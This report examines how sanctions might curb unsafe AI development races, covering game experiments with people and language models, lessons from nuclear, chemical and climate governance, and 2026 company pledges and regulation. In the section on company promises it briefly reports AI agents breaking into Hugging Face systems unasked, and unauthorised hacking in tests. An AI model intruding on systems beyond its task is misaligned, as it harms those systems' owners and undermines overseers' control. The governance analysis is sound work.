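Retaliation probably escalated unsafe play more than it deterred it. Participants played unsafe more than half the time despite the risk of retaliation, and a rival who goes from 50 to 65 per cent unsafe after a provocation gives them little reason to hold back. The experiment had no group in which retaliation was impossible, so it cannot show whether fear of retaliation kept anyone safe.

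If trailing players do take more risks, a sanction that slows an offender could provoke more unsafe development. A fine would avoid this, but the offender would keep its lead.

### Language models in the same race

The August 2026 study had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study gives a breakdown by risk for the five small ones:

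| Share of unsafe moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models responded to risk more than people did. Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Over the first five rounds, with all risk levels combined, people were unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for Opus 5 and 22 per cent for Sonnet 5.

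People also differed from one another much more than copies of a model did. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among people, but only two in Opus 5's races. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last move was little help in predicting its next one. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful predictor, but even a statistical model that included it scored only 54 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

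Instructions affected the models' play far more than measured taste for risk affected people's. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

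Theory suggests that safety is harder to sustain with more competitors. The researchers ran races of three, four and five companies with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

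### Has anyone tested sanctions in a race?

None of these races included a separate sanction. The nearest test of institutional punishment is in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), where copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large played a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer saved 0.5 units by skipping safety work but lost 1.5 if the regulator was strict. So if the user adopted the product either way, the developer did better by complying when the regulator was strict more than a third of the time.

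Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o mostly complied at first and then complied less, while compliance among those played by Mistral Large dipped and then recovered. The game had no rival developer, and there was no version without the fine for comparison.

Role-playing games come closer to real politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The people who ran the sessions recalled that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. They also recalled that cooperation usually needed government intervention, and that deception was common even under agreements to slow down. These are the impressions of people who also helped design the game. Only 17 sessions have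 written records, and the study did not compare different rules. The impressions still suggest that an experiment should let players hide breaches of an agreement.

The experiment would also need human players. When Teo added punishment to a public goods game, the models contributed slightly less in the final round, whereas people had contributed about 12 tokens more.

No published race experiment appears to have tested peer punishment, institutional punishment or commitments. *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a Teesside University project that began in May 2023, set out to study sanctions, rewards and safety agreements with paid participants in an AI race. The university still lists the project as active, but the only publication it lists for it is Bova and colleagues' theoretical paper on auditors. Fernández Domingos and Han name commitment, monitoring and liability as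 subjects for future experiments.

### An experiment that would test them

The two-player race needs only small changes. A maximum risk of 60 per cent would suit it, because safe play is then better for both players but people were still unsafe more than half the time. The experimenters would assign pairs at random to six versions, or arms, all running over the same period:

| Arm | What changes |
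|---|---|
| No sanction | Nothing |
| Restricted peer punishment | After each round, a player can pay 2 units to take half a step from a rival that was unsafe |
| Open peer punishment | The same, but players can also punish a safe rival |
| Institutional punishment | The computer takes half a step for every unsafe move, and each player pays 0.5 units a round for this |
| Bare pledge | Before the race, each player says whether they promise to be safe, and sees the other's answer |
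| Pledge with a penalty | If both promise, the institutional rules apply; if either refuses, there are no sanctions |

The automatic sanction of half a step cancels the lead from one unsafe move. In a nine-round race between otherwise safe players, such a move would still earn 1.4 units more, but it would raise the risk of losing about 60 units by about 7 percentage points, an expected loss of about 4 units. The sanction should therefore deter anyone who cares only about money.

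With open peer punishment, some players would probably sabotage safe rivals, a danger that the theoretical models exclude. Spending 2 units to take half a step from a safe rival can win the race with no risk of a setback. Comparing the two peer arms would show how much damage this sabotage does.

The main measure would be the share of unsafe moves in each arm. This share should include pairs in which a player refused to promise, so that selection does not distort the result. The experimenters should also compare earnings after all costs and record how often players return to safe moves after an unsafe one.

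Given how much individuals varied in the 2026 data, about 135 pairs per arm should be enough to detect a 10-point fall in unsafe play in any of the five new arms. This would require about 1,600 people and, at the original rates of pay, at most about £11,000 in payments to those who finish.

A second round could use groups of three, so that players can leave the punishing to someone else. Another could use pairs but hide half of all unsafe moves from the rival and the computer. The penalty in those pairs would have to be larger than half a step, because otherwise an offender who escaped detection would win the race and one who was caught would still tie. With a penalty of a full step, a single unsafe move followed by safe play would earn about 56 units on average before the fee, just below the 59 that each of two safe players can expect. However, a player who was caught might try again.

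## How sanctions have worked in other industries and in treaties

Players in the paid races could lose a few pounds at most. Companies and governments have far more at stake, and they can hire lawyers, lobby for weaker rules or withdraw. Four cases show how sanctions work under those conditions. American nuclear operators joined a body that puts pressure on careless members and is backed by a regulator. Chemical companies promised to take care, but for years nobody penalised those that didn't. The Montreal Protocol threatened penalties for countries that stayed out, while the Kyoto Protocol had penalties only for countries that joined. These are famous successes and failures, so they can suggest why a sanction worked but not how often sanctions work.

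### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Operators had realised that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), quotes the institute's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The Price-Anderson Act also requires all the other operators to contribute once an accident exhausts one operator's insurance, which in effect makes them one another's insurers, as the blogger Jack Devanney puts it.

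The institute inspects every plant about every two years. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, this covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspection teams include staff from rival operators, and chief executives hear the results in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The chief executives also meet privately once a year to see a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

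A bad inspection is enough to trigger a sanction, even if there has been no accident. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but it can take its complaints to a company's board. A presentation published by CSIS, an American research institute, lists leadership changes and even shutdowns among the possible results. Poor ratings also affect insurance premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside the institute could hardly get insurance. Members jointly fund the inspections and lend staff to carry them out, so no operator has to confront a rival alone. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, says in slides for Stanford University's CISAC that the institute is independent of both its members and the regulator.

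Peer pressure had limits, however. In December 1985 the institute concluded that performance at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was still declining, according to the campaign group TMIA. The plant ran for another 15 months, until the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered it to close on 31 March 1987 after control room operators had repeatedly slept on duty (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). In a letter in the NRC's files, the owner later admitted that its own efforts since 1984 had not corrected the root causes.

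The institute can also call on the regulator. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that it had done so twice by about 2000, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignores a confidential warning therefore risks losing the income from a whole plant. But the regulator was not always such a strong threat. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the regulator had let serious safety problems persist and lacked the resources or commitment to do its job.

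Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time when the institute began and more than 90 per cent later. This suggests better management, but it does not measure the risk of a major accident. Owners earn more when their reactors run, so they had reason to improve even without the institute, and the government had also tightened its rules after 1979. Every operator belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

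### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. They note that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

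King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

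Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, and when the analysis controlled for fixed differences between companies, it could be due to chance. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance, because outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

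Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower estimate is evidence that an unenforced promise can have some effect. One possible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion harms a company's own plant and staff, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

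The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how chemical companies' share prices changed in the five days after an accident at another firm. Their data covered 92 accidents and 735 companies between 1980 and 2000.

| Period | Average fall in the share price of other firms in the same branch |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
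| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The protection arose because accidents at member companies did less damage to everyone else. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could enjoy the better reputation without joining. The finding also complicates the argument that a shared reputation leads companies to police one another, because they can protect that reputation by reassuring the public, which can be cheaper than reducing the danger.

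The programme was slow to adopt outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. Companies began reviewing one another in 1996, but when the group repeated its survey two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information. The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, says that the research by King and Lenox helped bring about the programme's reform.

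Certification appears to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a modest benefit. One likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, not how much it polluted. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a safety procedure could make the same mistake.

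### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept producing them and taken business from countries that joined. The treaty therefore bans members from trading these chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this threat was so effective that members never had to carry it out.

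The treaty penalises countries for staying out, so a country cannot escape the penalty by refusing to promise anything. In Han and colleagues' race model, players could avoid punishment by refusing to commit, although their partners then raced against them. A country outside the treaty loses its markets in member countries. Members also give up some trade, but they keep production from moving abroad to escape the rules, which makes their threat believable. The penalty presumably grew as more countries joined, since each closed another market to those still outside.

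Poor countries also received money for joining. By July 2007, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covered poor countries' compliance costs. Poor countries also had more time to meet the same final limits. Rewards in the commitment models could likewise attract participants whom punishment alone could not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also counts the treaty's procedures for compliance and for tightening its limits among the treaty's important innovations.

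Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and Barrett says it was clear by 1998 that it would protect the ozone layer. He acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss threatened every country with more skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones, so they could replace the sales they lost. The treaty might therefore have attracted most large producers even without the trade ban. The ban probably mattered more for countries that could have gained by taking over the production others abandoned.

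Violations were easier to detect than they would be in AI, because banned chemicals can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising unexpectedly, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, with an average cut of about 5 per cent. Its compliance rules look strict on paper, since a country that exceeds its limit by 100 tonnes must cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period.

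Barrett explains why this penalty could not deter anyone. Suppose a country would have accepted a limit of 900 tonnes for the next period, and a penalty of 130 tonnes reduces that to 770. Because countries negotiate each new limit and can refuse to sign, it could hold out for a limit of 1,030 tonnes and still be allowed 900 after the penalty. It could also miss the next target and carry the debt forward again. Moreover, the rules were not legally binding, because the parties had not adopted the amendment this required.

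Other members could also bar an offender from trading emission permits, but this would hurt some of them too. Barring a large seller would make permits more expensive for everyone who needed to buy them, and barring a large buyer would reduce sellers' income, so either group might resist the ban.

The Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for staying out or leaving. The United States never ratified it, and Canada and Japan then demanded more generous accounting for their forests before they would ratify. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first commitment period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period.

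Kyoto differed from Montreal in more than its weak penalties. Cutting greenhouse gases meant changing how countries produced most of their energy, and the benefits were distant and uneven. The limits were also lax for some countries, including Russia, which received far more permits than it needed. Barrett concludes that a treaty has to secure participation, compliance and substantial cuts together, because pressure on one often leads countries to weaken another. For instance, countries facing a harsher penalty may negotiate easier targets.

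Conditional offers also failed to persuade other rich countries to match Europe's climate proposals. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one. They refused, and the Community dropped the idea. Before the Kyoto agreement, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same, but it settled for 8 per cent. In laboratory experiments, such conditions helped when everybody stood to gain by signing an agreement. The other governments may not have thought they would gain, or may have expected Europe to act anyway.

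### Clubs that penalise non-members

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization, where an institution judges the breach and the injured country imposes the penalty. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation ruled against the tariffs. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat worked, but by then the American steel industry had had well over a year of protection, and in an AI race an offender might have won in that time.

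In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled whether a similar threat could persuade countries to join a climate treaty. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, only agreements that demand very little are stable without a penalty, but even a small tariff can sustain a large club that makes deep cuts in emissions. A modest tariff can also benefit the countries that impose it, so they have less reason to back down.

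Barrett had objected in 2008 that a trade penalty of this kind may be too costly to impose if it is harsh enough to change a large country's policy, and that countries that consider the rules unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but many of the countries likely to be penalised would have to agree. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points out that the existing conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, but only in what they cover.

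An AI club could close its members' markets to developers that skip safety tests, wherever they are based. In a short race, however, a developer might give up those customers to win. Withholding something developers need to build their systems, such as advanced chips, would also slow them down, but the club's members would have to control most of the supply.

### What AI development has in common with these cases

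| | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does one party's accident hurt the others? | Does taking care mean falling behind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes, through inspections | Yes, severely | Hardly |
| Chemical companies | Emissions yes, management practices mostly no | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Somewhat |
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly | All countries share the damage | Little, once substitutes existed |
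| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, from emission records | All countries share the damage, unevenly | Yes, in energy-intensive industries |
| AI developers | Often not before release | Probably, but rivals may also gain | Yes |

The greatest difficulty for AI is seeing what developers do. The chemical companies' emission reports were public, but King and Lenox still needed years of data and careful adjustments to show that members were doing no better. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who can investigate individual firms. No public record shows how thoroughly each AI developer tests its unreleased systems. Inspectors with the access that nuclear operators grant would come closest to providing that information.

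It is less clear whether an accident at one AI company would hurt the rest. Barnett and King cite earlier research in which a drug recall cut the share prices of rival drug companies by about 1 per cent, and recalls by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than they cost the company at fault. Customers and politicians who cannot tell one AI system from another might react in the same way. But a developer could gain from an accident that stopped only its rival. Nuclear operators had little to gain from each other's accidents because regulation limited competition between them, and they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons.

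AI developers could create some of that common interest by contract. If each developer had to pay part of the damages from any other's accident, as nuclear operators do, all of them would have a reason to demand inspections and to exclude a careless company from the scheme. The scheme would have to be compulsory or offer something developers need, since otherwise the careless ones would stay out. Even then, it could cover only accidents small enough for the companies to pay for.

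The nuclear and chemical industries each acted after a disaster frightened them. A first AI disaster might be small enough for the AI industry to respond in the same way, but rules that depend on such a disaster would come too late to protect its victims.

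## What AI companies have promised and what regulators can do

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. AI companies made many of their current promises in the months after the break-in.

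### The companies' own safety policies

Anthropic published the first company safety policy of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new capability level before it had adequate safeguards for that level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the reason. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now makes its promises about delay depend on its competitors:

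| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
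| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the case that originally worried Anthropic. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it has not promised to.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But the promise in the first row probably does not apply, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

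In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed a new model as its first with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, and it had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

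Both companies have therefore made a kind of conditional commitment, and a single careless company could weaken both promises. In the models, each developer knows whether its partner has signed. In practice, each company has to judge from outside how careful its rivals are, and it can gain by judging them careless. OpenAI has also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. It did so without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

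### What happens when a company breaks its own policy

A company that breaks its own policy mostly answers to itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses, which it lists in its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that a short interval led to rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but a company faces little threat of punishment if it can extend a deadline after missing it.

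Anthropic has since added internal checks. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safer. Certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made similar checks, which had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

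Even so, both companies have recently made real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. No regulator ordered any of this. The companies may have acted from conviction, or because another incident would have brought lawsuits and stricter laws, but we cannot tell which from their conduct alone.

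### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking;
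- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports.

Trump told journalists that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may make evaluations more consistent. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

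Outsiders can at least read the accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House kept its framework for the most advanced models private, which annoyed smaller developers. Because the public has not seen the framework's rules, it cannot criticise a company for breaking them.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, because a developer that learns of a rival's accident can check its own systems for the same fault.

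Both documents are bare pledges, and neither has a condition that releases careful companies if others cheat.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September are meant to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

By mid-October six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Other evaluators have less freedom.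 SecureBio, which is reviewing the risks from biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This conflict will probably recur, since the details of how a company trains a model are often commercially valuable and relevant to the model's safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to keep working with them, or to be invited in by other companies, has some reason to avoid disputes.

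Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, called the promise of evaluators excellent but said it had fallen somewhat short in practice, because the companies were giving less than full employee-like access. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubted that six people could audit a leading AI developer. He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

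Even with full access, METR could only publish what it found, and somebody else would have to impose any penalty.

### Pressure from rivals

AI companies seldom accept a loss in order to punish a rival, although models of peer punishment assume they do. They compete for staff instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

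Anthropic gives up almost nothing by imposing this sanction, since it gains an employee and the rival loses one, so the sanction avoids much of the second-order free-riding that weakens peer punishment. It also deprives rivals of staff they need and cannot easily replace. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the pressure works only on practices that applicants can see. A company could publish an impressive policy to attract staff and still cut its testing short. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

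Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on how others behave, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that races to set a good example may therefore add to the danger it wants to reduce. Mowshowitz objects that even the standard Anthropic sets is far too low to justify this.

Companies also match one another's promises. Soon after the September essay, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk replied only that "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. In November, OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposals would set adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and require companies to prove that their safeguards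 are adequate before crossing a threshold. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

Companies can match a rival's promises much more easily than its conduct. OpenAI proposed to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and according to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Rivals that wanted to hold one another to such a threshold would first need a measure they could all check.

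Public criticism comes mostly from people outside the companies. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed ways Anthropic seemed to have retreated from its principles. These included the February rewrite and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed unauthorised hacking incidents on a mistake in setting up the tests. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied at length with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Critics like Calvin resemble the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox wanted for the chemical industry, except that they cannot impose a penalty. They can embarrass a company that values its reputation for caution, but they have less influence over one that never claimed to be cautious.

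### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay a product, but if several competitors agree to delay theirs, customers may have to wait longer or pay more. A court could treat such an agreement much like a cartel's limit on output, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse it.

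A conditional commitment, such as "we will slow down if you do", is therefore legally awkward. It works by linking one company's decision to another's, and a plaintiff would look for that link as evidence of an agreement. Sharing test methods or warnings about accidents is probably less risky than agreeing on release dates, since it need not restrict what anyone sells.

On 18 September 2026, soon after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing AI as an illegal agreement among competitors. To win, they would have to show more than similar opinions. But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage joint restraint even if the plaintiffs would lose, because the companies would still have to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents.

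The difference in penalties makes the problem worse. Under the Sherman Act, a company convicted of criminal conspiracy can be fined $100 million or more, and customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. California's AI safety law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A cautious company lawyer might well conclude that making a safety agreement with rivals is riskier for the company than neglecting safety.

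Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges of safety information are acceptable. Guidance would give weaker protection to an agreement to slow down, because it does not normally stop private plaintiffs from suing.

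Companies can avoid much of the problem if a law sets the pace for all of them. They are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would restrict competition.

### Official sanctions

| Enforcer | What it can punish | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models, including misleading answers to the office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
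| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own published framework | $1 million per violation | No known fine |
| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Failures to publish and follow safety plans or report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
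| US Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive claims to consumers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | No known case over a promise about frontier AI safety |

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The legal commentary site Mondaq dates them to 29 August, though accounts differ on the day. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

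If the answers are unsatisfactory, the office can evaluate a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the European Union. Businesses that build products on a company's model can also file formal complaints against the company. This combines peer and institutional punishment, but a business that depends on the model may hesitate to complain because the company could cut off its access.

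California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that develop very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and both laws make a company's own commitments partly enforceable.

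The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's broken public promise as deception. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A developer that advertised tests it had never run might face a similar case, though the first result would usually be an order rather than a fine. The commission would find it harder to act on a policy full of phrases such as "we expect" and "we may adjust". In 2025 the Trump administration ordered a review of the commission's earlier investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

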